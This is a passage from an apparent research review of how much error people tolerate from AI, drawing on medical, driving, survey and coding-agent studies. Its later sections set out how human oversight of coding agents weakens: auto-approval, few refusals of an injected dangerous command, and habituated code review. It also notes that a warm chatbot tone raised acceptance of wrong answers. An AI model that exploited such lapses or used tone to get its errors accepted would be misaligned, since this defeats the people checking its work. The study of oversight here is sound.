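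In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women were much more willing to accept mistakes from a radiologist than from an AI. They felt that people naturally make mistakes, but most expected healthcare technology to make none. Two of them argued more convincingly that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm, whereas an AI's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic. If the same fault affects every clinic that uses a program, it makes sense to demand a lower error rate from the program than from any one doctor.

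Patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, showed much less of a double standard in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence* (2026). They ranked options that differed in several features, which let the researchers estimate how much each one mattered. The error rate and a second check of the result mattered most. It made little difference whether a human or an AI made the decision, and almost none whether a human or an AI did the checking. Several participants still wrote that AI should not be used at all. Asking people directly about humans and machines may lead them to emphasize a difference that matters less to them when they choose between whole services.

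Even people who agree that AI should be compared with humans may disagree about which human to use. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said an AI's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist.

### Driverless cars and trains

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, summarize a 2020 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that the public wanted self-driving cars to be substantially safer than human drivers. One reason, according to earlier work by Nees, is that most people think they drive better than average. A driver who believes their own crash risk is half the average would expect to double it by switching to a car that is only as safe as the average driver. Shariff and colleagues also point to greater moral outrage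 when a machine causes the harm.

However, Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants also wanted ordinary cars to be much safer, so some of the extra safety people demand from self-driving cars may be safety they want from any car. These studies also measured attitudes, which may not predict how people respond to a real robotaxi crash.

In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) had people judge individual errors. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants assessed a system that was supposed to detect everyone near a railway track. They saw 48 sequences of ten images, each shown beside a copy with red patches marking the people the system had found. Müller placed the patches by hand instead of using a real AI, to control which people the system appeared to miss. Participants rated each sequence from 0 to 100.

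Perfect detection scored 95.0 on average. The average fell to 66.2 when the system missed someone who was relatively hard to see, and to 53.9 when it missed someone in plain sight. Even when the missed person was barely visible, the average was only about 70. Most of the drop therefore came from missing anyone at all, and less of it depended on how visible the person was.

The ratings only loosely followed the failure rate. Sequences scored 68.9 when the system missed someone in two of the ten images, but about 56 whether it missed them in three or all ten. They depended more on how dangerous the miss was. Failing to mark a hard-to-see person on the tracks just ahead of the train scored 36.3, compared with 81.9 for someone far away and clear of its path. Müller had told participants that the system could not judge danger, but they apparently took the danger into account anyway.

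These ratings show how sharply people mark down a system for visible errors. They don't measure the failure rate people would tolerate, because a participant who scored the system at 70 didn't say whether they would accept its use on a train.

### Accepting answers that turn out wrong

Dietvorst showed participants the model's errors, and Müller showed participants each missed person. Chatbot users usually have to find errors themselves, and experiments that leave participants to do the same get very different results.

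Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, had 917 people in the United States and Britain answer three rounds of three questions about online videos. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For one group, the assistant began giving plausible false answers without warning in the third round. Participants in this group who had not watched the relevant part of the video got about 20% of that round's questions right. The group's confidence in its answers still averaged around 4.5 out of 5, about the same as with a helpful assistant or no assistant.

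Between the first round and the third, the share of questions people answered by asking the AI without watching the relevant segment rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for longer ones. The assistant was designed to be accurate in the first two rounds, so most of the growth in reliance followed correct answers and doesn't show that people were getting used to errors.

Their trust did exceed what the evidence supported. Even someone who had confirmed that all six earlier answers were right could conclude only that the error rate was below about 39%, with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). People who had skipped the videos had even less evidence. The experiment resembles the false assurance from success that Barkett and colleagues worry about at AI companies, but it provides little evidence about how many known errors people would tolerate.

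A minority did become more careful. With short videos, people asked the AI and then checked its answer against the video on 15.7% of questions when it was misleading and 7.9% when it was helpful. With longer videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on about half of them. They made checking easier with a button beside the chatbot that opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. About 87% of participants used some source of help at least once, but that includes people who only sent the chatbot another message. Not counting AI tools, 82 people opened at least one web page for every question and 63 never opened any.

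Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on how often people opened those pages. They checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, and much less if they trusted chatbots in general.

Checking didn't reliably help either. Visiting more ordinary web pages had no significant relationship with accuracy, though consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources conflict or nearly fit, so the answers were unusually hard to check. Still, the earlier illustration's assumption that checking catches every error is too optimistic for some tasks.

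The researchers also gave some people a warm chatbot that used emojis and emotional language. When the chatbot's answers were wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were about twice those for a neutral chatbot (p = 0.03). The evidence is fairly weak, because warmth did not significantly reduce people's accuracy on those questions or significantly affect agreement across all questions. If the effect is real, a company could make people more likely to accept its chatbot's errors by changing only its tone.

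General warnings seem to do little to stop overreliance, meaning acting on a wrong AI output that a check would have exposed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on hallucinations and other AI errors. In one, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they responded to its diagnostic advice. In another, describing where a system tends to fail worked better. Citing sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

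All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulated examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. An experiment that records only the final answer can't distinguish someone who believed the chatbot because they expected too few errors from someone who doubted it but didn't bother to check, and who may have knowingly accepted the risk.

People who usually follow an AI aren't necessarily being careless. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images before seeing an AI's recommendation. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its recommendation 79.2% of the time, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, only 32% were correct. Professors rejected it more often than trainees. Too much suspicion may have been a bigger problem here than too much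 trust.

### How people can be both strict and careless

The two sets of results are consistent if people judge the errors they notice harshly but miss many others. Suppose the Copenhagen staff apply their average limit of 6.8% to the knee program, and it is wrong 13% of the time. It would appear to exceed that limit only if they noticed more than about half of its errors (6.8 ÷ 13 = 52%). If they noticed a quarter, it would appear to be wrong about 3% of the time, and they could keep using it without relaxing their standard.

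Enforcing a strict limit also takes more work than stating one. Yazan and colleagues paid participants £12.50 an hour plus 10p for each accurate answer. Even if participants had known that the chatbot was wrong half the time, and checking always corrected its errors, the average gain from checking an answer would have been 5p, or about 14 seconds' pay at the hourly rate. By that measure, the 82 people who opened outside pages for every question may have checked more than the money justified.

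The participants who skipped it may have been saving effort on a trivial quiz, so their behaviour can't show that they would accept a wrong answer about their medication. Equally, a patient who says that an AI must never miss an emergency may still rely on a chatbot at night, when the alternative is to wait for a doctor.

Overreliance in these experiments is therefore poor evidence that people now tolerate a higher failure rate. Algorithm aversion isn't much protection, because people can't react to an error they haven't noticed. When an error becomes obvious, as with the first patient in Copenhagen, they may suddenly turn against a system whose failure rate hasn't changed.

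### Testing people after they have seen errors

To test whether exposure changes standards, researchers have to show people errors and then measure what they will accept. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing this. The researchers had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

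| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Success rate at which the bid breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

The last column is the bid divided by the $0.50 reward. People who had watched the tool succeed nine times in ten bid as if it would work for them only about half the time. They may have disliked the risk, or doubted that they could write good prompts. The bids also responded only mildly to the tool's record. The observed success rate fell by 40 percentage points from the best group to the worst, but the break-even rate fell by only 12 points.

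Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about one cent more than failures on complex ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Müller's participants did penalize obvious mistakes more, but they were marking the errors themselves, whereas Anthis and colleagues asked people to bet on future results.

More errors made people less willing to pay, and there was no sign of habituation. But habituation would have been hard to detect, because people who had watched five failures also had good reason to expect more, which would lower their bids. To separate these effects, the researchers could have told everyone that a new tool fails on exactly 20% of tasks and then taken bids for it. If people who had seen five failures bid more than people who had seen one, that would suggest exposure had made them more tolerant.

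One small piece of evidence from real work points towards stricter standards. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software to prioritize chest X-rays in an NHS setting* reports interviews with staff before and after their hospital introduced a program that flags suspicious X-rays. Beforehand, radiologists and radiographers predicted that they would accept some false alarms, which they preferred to missed cancers. Afterwards, they said the program raised too many, and few found the level acceptable. They may have met more false alarms than they had imagined, but using the program did not make its errors seem normal to them.

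These experiments don't cover years of use. Dietvorst's business school task and the average session in the chatbot warmth experiment each took about 20 minutes, and Møller and colleagues told participants to expect the same. In sessions that short, nobody sees a colleague skip a check without consequences or inherits a relaxed rule from a predecessor. Most participants also worked alone on tasks with no safety rule to break, so the experiments can't test the normalization of deviance.

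Researchers could test gradual adaptation by randomly assigning people to assistants with different error rates for three months, pointing out every error, and then offering everyone the same new tool with a stated failure rate. No published experiment seems to have done this.

Repeating the acceptable-error surveys would be cheaper. The Copenhagen answers from 2022 and the Swedish ones from 2025 can't show a trend, because the surveys asked different kinds of people different questions about different conditions. But Lenskjold and colleagues needed only two questions and a phone app, and a hospital could ask the same two every year.

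## What users say about AI errors in surveys

The hospital staff in Copenhagen named an error rate they would accept, but pollsters rarely ask chatbot users for one. They usually ask whether people trust AI, how much accuracy matters to them, what problems they have had and how often they check the output. Some of these surveys have tens of thousands of respondents, but they were not designed to measure tolerance for errors.

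Trust is the most common topic, but like Fox-Glassman and Weber's judgments of acceptable risk, it mixes the failure rate people expect with the one they tolerate. Suppose a translator tolerates errors in 5% of sentences and expects a chatbot to make them in 3%. She will say she trusts it. If she then learns that the real figure is 8%, she will stop trusting it, although her standard has not changed.

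### Accuracy at work and at home

In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) asked about standards more directly. In September 2024 they surveyed 300 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia through Prolific, an online panel. They asked how important it was that the AI tools people used for work gave accurate information or outputs, then asked the same about tools for personal life. Answers ran from 1, "not at all important", to 5, "extremely important".

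Of the 170 people in the main analysis, 24.1% chose "extremely important" for work and 8.8% for personal life. Adding those who chose "very important" raises the shares to 67.0% and 32.9%. The gap between work and personal life is much too large to be chance, but the sample is smaller than it should be. The 170 are supposed to be everyone who answered both questions. According to the paper's table of missing answers, 14.0% of the 300 respondents skipped the work question and 14.3% skipped the personal one, so at least 215 should have answered both.

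Ratings of how important accuracy is also don't measure how many errors people will accept. A lawyer might call accuracy extremely important and still use a tool that gets one draft in ten wrong, because she reads every draft. Besanson and Todeschini didn't define "accurate" for their respondents, and they acknowledge that some may have taken it to mean no errors at all while others allowed for minor ones.

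The survey does show that the same person can have different standards in different settings. Anyone looking for a trend could therefore mistake a change in how people use AI for a change in their standards. If people who used AI mainly for work start using it for recipes and holiday plans too, the average error rate they accept across all their uses will go up, even if they are as strict as ever about each one.

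People who relied more on AI at work were less likely to demand more accuracy at work than in their private lives. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that people who rely heavily on AI may be comfortable with occasional errors, as would be expected if people gradually adapt to them. But people who already had relaxed standards may have been more willing to rely on AI.

The statistics are ambiguous too. The outcome was whether someone rated work higher than personal life, and the model controlled for whether they had given work the top rating. People who had could avoid being stricter at work only by giving personal life the top rating as well. For them, the result would mean that heavy users had higher standards in their personal lives, not lower standards at work.

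### Developers' trust, and a question that changed

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. More than 49,000 people responded in 2025. According to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 46% did not trust the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% the year before. Over the same period, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%.

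LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025) reports that 33% of developers trusted AI's accuracy, down from 43%. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts the share at 29%, down from 40%. Both versions show a fall of ten or eleven percentage points. Only 3% of developers said they highly trusted the output, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

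The most common frustration, mentioned by 45% of developers, was answers that were "almost right, but not quite". Two thirds said they were spending more time fixing such code. Almost-right code takes a lot of effort to check because it looks plausible and often runs, so a developer might prefer a tool that failed more often but more obviously.

Developers' trust in AI fell as their use of it rose, though one might have expected trust to rise too if everyday use made people comfortable with AI's errors. But developers may only have learned that the tools failed more often than they had thought. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* adds that distrust was greater among experienced developers, 20% of whom "highly" distrusted AI. The shifting baseline theory predicts this, since experienced developers remember older tools best. It would also happen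 if they were better at spotting mistakes or gave the AI harder work.

In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Stack Overflow asked developers how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow, and offered a new set of answers. 14,304 people answered the question.

| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
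| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow added up the four answers in its 2026 survey that begin with "I trust it", got 87%, and described this as a huge increase from 31% a year earlier. The comparison doesn't show that trust rose, because the answer options changed. In 2025, 33% trusted AI's accuracy, 46% distrusted it, and about a fifth did neither. The 2026 survey had no neutral answer, and most of its options described some form of trust.

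A developer who reads every line of AI code because so much of it is wrong would probably have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy. In 2026, the answer that fits her best is the first one in the table, which Stack Overflow counts as trust. She could have moved from the distrust group to the trust group without changing her mind. Grouping the answers differently would produce an equally bad comparison, in which trust falls from the 33% who trusted AI's accuracy in 2025 to the 22.9% who trust it for many tasks in 2026.

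The 31% figure is also odd. It doesn't match either of the trust figures reported for 2025, but it does match the share of developers who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024, as given in the 2025 press release. If Stack Overflow took the number from there, it compared trust in one year with distrust in another.

Developers' general opinion of AI is a better guide to what happened. The share with a favourable view fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025 and was 62% in 2026, so the decline seems to have levelled off. It would be strange for trust to nearly triple while opinion barely moved, especially as Stack Overflow thinks the technology may have improved "by leaps and bounds" during the year.

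Taken on its own, the 2026 question is more informative than the old one. Four in five developers chose an answer that limited their trust to output they could easily verify, to low-risk tasks or to work without important decisions. The failure rate people tolerate should depend on the same things. Developers' reported use of AI is consistent with these answers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% say they use it to generate code in areas they know well, but only 20% to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. If Stack Overflow keeps these answers in 2027, the most useful figure to compare will be the share who trust AI with important decisions, which was 6.6% in 2026, although better tools could raise it without anyone lowering their standards.

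### The same question in 2022 and 2024

A survey of the general public has kept its wording more stable. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They defined trust as a willingness to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. They could compare the answers from 17 of the countries with results from 2022.

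In those countries, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024. The share who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. The drop in willingness looks smaller as an average, which went from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale where 4 means "neither willing nor unwilling". The change also varied widely between countries. Willingness halved in Japan, from 43% to 21%, but did not fall in five of the 17.

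Gillespie and colleagues think that experience with AI made people more aware of its limitations and more careful about relying on it. This is plausible, and it would be the opposite of growing used to errors. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and people probably thought of different products when they read "AI system" before and after its release, even though the wording stayed the same. Someone who was thinking of a film recommendation in 2022 and a chatbot's medical advice in 2024 could give a lower answer the second time without having changed their standards.

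The study also provides the clearest measure of how many people use AI without trusting it. Across all 47 countries, 66% of respondents used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. The share is higher if some of those who trusted AI did not use it regularly.

Using AI doesn't necessarily make people distrust it. Those who trusted AI more also tended to use it more (r = 0.48), and both trust and regular use were higher in emerging economies than in rich ones. Distrust seems to discourage use, but often not enough to stop it.

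Some of this distrust is about things other than errors. While 65% of people had faith in AI's technical ability, including its accuracy, only 52% thought it was safe, secure and ethical. Someone may distrust a chatbot because of what the company does with their data, yet be satisfied with its answers.

Many people also feel they have little choice about using AI. Half of the employees in the Melbourne study worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. *AI*, a report by Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues on a survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026, found that most people thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. If people feel they can't avoid AI, their continued use is weak evidence that they tolerate its errors.

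The British survey is also evidence against a simple version of the shifting baseline theory. Members of Generation Z, who are in their teens and twenties, were more likely than older people to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use and to think AI had more risks than benefits. They grew up with the technology but don't seem to have become complacent about it, although "risks" covers far more than wrong answers.

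### What a yearly tolerance question would need

No survey of users seems to have asked the same question about acceptable error rates year after year. The Melbourne question about willingness to rely on AI comes closest, but it doesn't specify how often the AI fails. A better question might be: "An AI tool summarises your work emails. One summary in 50 contains a false statement, and you won't have time to check. Would you use it?" Pollsters could vary the error rate between respondents and ask some about a human assistant instead, to find out whether people were becoming more lenient towards AI or towards mistakes in general.

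Such a question wouldn't need an enormous sample. Suppose about half of 1,000 people accept a given error rate one year, and a pollster asks a fresh 1,000 the next. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is

√(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

A change of about 4.4 points would be statistically significant. With 14,304 respondents in each year, as many as answered Stack Overflow's trust question, 1.2 points would be enough. But that calculation assumes random samples, and a large group of volunteers can differ from the previous year's by more than a point for reasons unrelated to AI.

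The pollster would also have to specify whether the question is about errors in the tool's answers or in the user's finished work. Suppose a tool gets 20% of answers wrong and its user corrects 19 of every 20 errors, leaving 1% of the answers in the finished work wrong. This user could truthfully report accepting an error rate of 20% or 1%. If the first figure rises over the years and the second stays the same, people are accepting worse tools, but those who depend on their work are no worse off.

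### Problems that users remember

Surveys about past problems cover errors that people noticed. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) contains the first results of a new tracker survey, conducted in April 2026. The researchers asked 899 university students and 837 workers who used AI whether AI had ever produced work or content with any of six problems. Among the students, 85% had encountered at least one, compared with 65% of the workers.

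| Problem | Students | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual errors or inaccuracies | 37% | 30% |
| Made-up sources, quotes or statistics | 31% | 18% |
| Missing important nuance or context | 30% | 26% |
| Wrong tone or style for the audience | 29% | 20% |
| Bland, generic text | 26% | 21% |
| Inappropriate or unhelpful advice | 25% | 18% |

The 85% counts everyone who reported any problem, so it isn't a failure rate. It includes people whose only complaint was dull writing, and it counts a student who caught one invented quotation in two years the same as one who catches them every week. Students also had more chances to encounter problems, since 77% of them used AI at least a few times a month, compared with 46% of workers.

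The follow-up question, about how much of a problem this had caused, is more relevant to tolerance. Among the students, 55% said it was a minor inconvenience or no real problem in the end, 36% a moderate problem and 9% a serious one. The workers' answers were similar. Most of these errors apparently did little harm, which helps explain why people put up with them. But the researchers asked only people who use AI, so anyone who had stopped using it after a serious error is missing from the results.

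King's College London could learn more by repeating the question. If more and more people call the same kinds of error "minor inconveniences", they may be getting used to these errors or getting better at catching them early. Asking when they noticed the mistake would help distinguish the two explanations.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a much larger study, has the same gap. It reports on interviews with 80,508 users of Claude, the company's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. An AI interviewer first asked users what they hoped for from AI, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%.

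People raised 2.3 concerns on average, so unreliability was often one of several. Of all the concerns, worry about jobs best predicted whether someone viewed AI favourably overall. So unreliability seems to be a widespread complaint that doesn't turn many users against AI, at least among people who have kept using it.

Anthropic also counted what people brought up anywhere in the interview. Unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions came up in 37% of interviews, and AI's help with decisions in 22%. Of those who complained of unreliability, 79% had seen it first-hand. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered it themselves, and lawyers were also the most likely to say that AI had already improved their decisions. They evidently think a tool that sometimes misleads them is still worth having, which is the trade-off between risk and benefit that Starr described. Nobody asked how often it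 could mislead them before they gave it up.

Some users object more to the work errors create than to the errors themselves. One American complained that an assistant which sounds sure but is often wrong imposes a permanent "fact-check tax". Such a user might accept the same error rate if the tool marked its doubtful answers.

### Whether people say they check

In the King's College London survey, 43% of students and 44% of workers who used AI said they usually or always checked its output before using it. Only 4% of students and 10% of workers said they never did. Students had run into many more problems than workers but did not report checking more often.

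Other surveys give different impressions of how often users check AI output. In the Melbourne study, 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, even if only rarely, and 42% had done so at least sometimes. In *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it.

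These figures could all be accurate. Someone who checks most answers but occasionally lets one through would count as a regular checker in the London survey, a double-checker in Pyae's survey and a person who relies on unevaluated output in the Melbourne survey. The same habit could therefore be cited as evidence of diligence or complacency.

Pyae examined whether people check a chatbot's answers because they distrust it. Only 37% of the participants agreed that they generally trusted its answers, and nearly half chose the midpoint. But people with less trust did not tend to check more. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.17. Pyae concludes that checking has become a routine, like proofreading, which people do even when they trust the source.

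The comments support this. One participant usually trusted the chatbot's responses but always checked them. When asked what would give them enough confidence to stop double-checking, another replied, "Nothing. This is an inherently probabilistic tool."

But the statistical result is fragile. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to all ten rating questions, the correlation between trust and checking went from 0.01 to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is consistent with a modest tendency to check less as trust rises. The study also measured trust and checking with one statement each, and imprecise measures make real relationships look weaker. Most participants were students, and three quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering, so their training may have taught them to check.

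The result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which people who trusted chatbots in general checked much less. Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people opened, while Pyae asked people to describe their own behaviour. The recorded behaviour deserves more weight, though both findings could be right if trusting users believe they check more than they do. Survey respondents may also overstate how much they check because they know it is the responsible answer. Gillespie and colleagues cite the same bias as a reason to suspect that careless use of AI at work is more common than employees admit.

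## How people check AI output in practice

Logs can reveal careless habits that people don't admit to in surveys. The most detailed logs come from coding agents, because the software records whether a user approved, refused or interrupted an action. Public code archives show whether anyone reviewed the resulting code and how soon somebody had to fix it.

### Approving each action, or stepping in

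Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with other companies' software built on Claude. At the time of the study, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, such as running a command, but they could switch to automatic approval. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

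Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from a user's instruction until the agent stops.

The rise in automatic approval could mean that people loosened their standards, and that users who once read every command now let many run unread because nothing terrible has happened so far. Rehberger warned about this habit. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32% of cases), so at least some were paying attention.

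But it's doubtful that the change of method explains the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose users interrupt a fixed percentage of turns in each kind of session, m with manual approval and a with automatic approval, and all sessions are equally long. Then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5 for new users

0.6m + 0.4a = 9 for experienced users

The solution is m = 1 and a = 21. Users would have to interrupt one turn in five when approval is automatic, and one in a hundred when it is manual. If the real difference is smaller, something else contributed, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks, which Anthropic also suggests. The interruption rate doesn't measure how closely people watch, because a user who is away and a user who watches a flawless session throughout both make no interruptions.

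Switching off approvals may also lose less checking than it seems to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Most of the requests were probably for safe commands. To test whether people would refuse a dangerous one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once per session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

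By that measure, a person who stops reading requests lets through 100 dangerous commands for every 86 they let through before. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and had less to lose than a real user.

### Other explanations for the Claude Code figures

The share of users who approve automatically could double from 20% to 40% even if nobody changed their approval habits. Suppose 100 people start using Claude Code, and 20 of them always approve automatically. If 50 of the other 80 stop using it, those 20 make up 40% of the remaining users. Anthropic's comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day, which few newcomers ever do.

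Anthropic also released better models between heavy users' first and 750th sessions. In addition, people who would have preferred automatic approval from the start count as cautious until they change the default setting. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans have by default used an automated check instead of asking the user. If users approve fewer actions themselves after that date, the main reason will be Anthropic's change to the default.

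Anthropic studied its own product and benefits commercially if people feel comfortable leaving an agent to work alone. It also used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions. Outsiders can't inspect the sessions.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff show how hard it is to separate the effect of better models from that of looser checking. From August to December 2025, human interventions fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic doesn't give the success rates. If they rose from 30% to 60%, failures would have fallen by 43%, and staff could have intervened less without becoming more tolerant of errors.

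*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller, independent set of logs, covering almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the finished code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Yet users interrupted Claude Code at a steady rate over the period. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and responded in one of these ways about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

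These developers were still actively involved, but they may have missed more flaws. Where agents wrote nearly all the code, a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote it all. Users also kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% when they and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that users may have kept more because the agent's output suited the task better or because they were less critical of it.

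### Who reviews AI-written code

On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, a programmer or AI agent usually proposes a change as a pull request, which other people can review before someone merges it into the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. That share is less alarming when compared with how people treat each other's code. The following figures, calculated from the paper's counts, cover projects with pull requests from both agents and people.

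| Review received | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| From AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| From at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in reviewing almost the same share of agents' pull requests as of other people's, but what they did in those reviews differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on other people's.

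Human review of agents' code seems to have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for human-written pull requests. If people were simply getting used to AI errors, we would expect human review to have become less common.

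The result depends heavily on what counts as a review. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Figures from Duma and colleagues imply that no human reviewed 69% of human-written pull requests, compared with 14% in Agarwal and colleagues' data. The gap may exist partly because Agarwal and colleagues looked only at merged code, but it is large enough to suggest that the two teams also defined review differently.

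The best evidence for declining scrutiny comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the same 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents between January and July 2025. They approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

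Yu and colleagues think reviewers got into the habit of approving. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as thoroughly. This inference is weak because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. They found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments, but an approval probably needs fewer comments than a request for changes anyway.

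*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same 400 reviewers, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no significant decline in how specific or constructive the comments were. This weakens the case further, because we might expect a bored reviewer to write vaguer comments as well as fewer.

Agarwal's team found that more agent code gets a human reviewer, but each reviewer may approve it more readily. Other figures suggest stricter review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human ones in data from the software company LinearB. Both results could come from worse code, stricter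 reviewers or a mixture.

Scientists who write their own software often have no reviewer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed accounts collected in mid-2025 from 527 researchers, who each described one recent task. When asked how they decided the AI's output was acceptable, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. Running a program reveals crashes, but it may not reveal a wrong formula that produces a believable number.

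These accounts are recollections, and researchers may have done checks they didn't mention. More importantly, O'Brien and colleagues note that testing of scientific software was already informal or absent by conventional measures before these tools arrived. The accounts describe limited checking, but without an earlier survey that used the same question, they can't show that checking has declined.

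### Whether more defects get through

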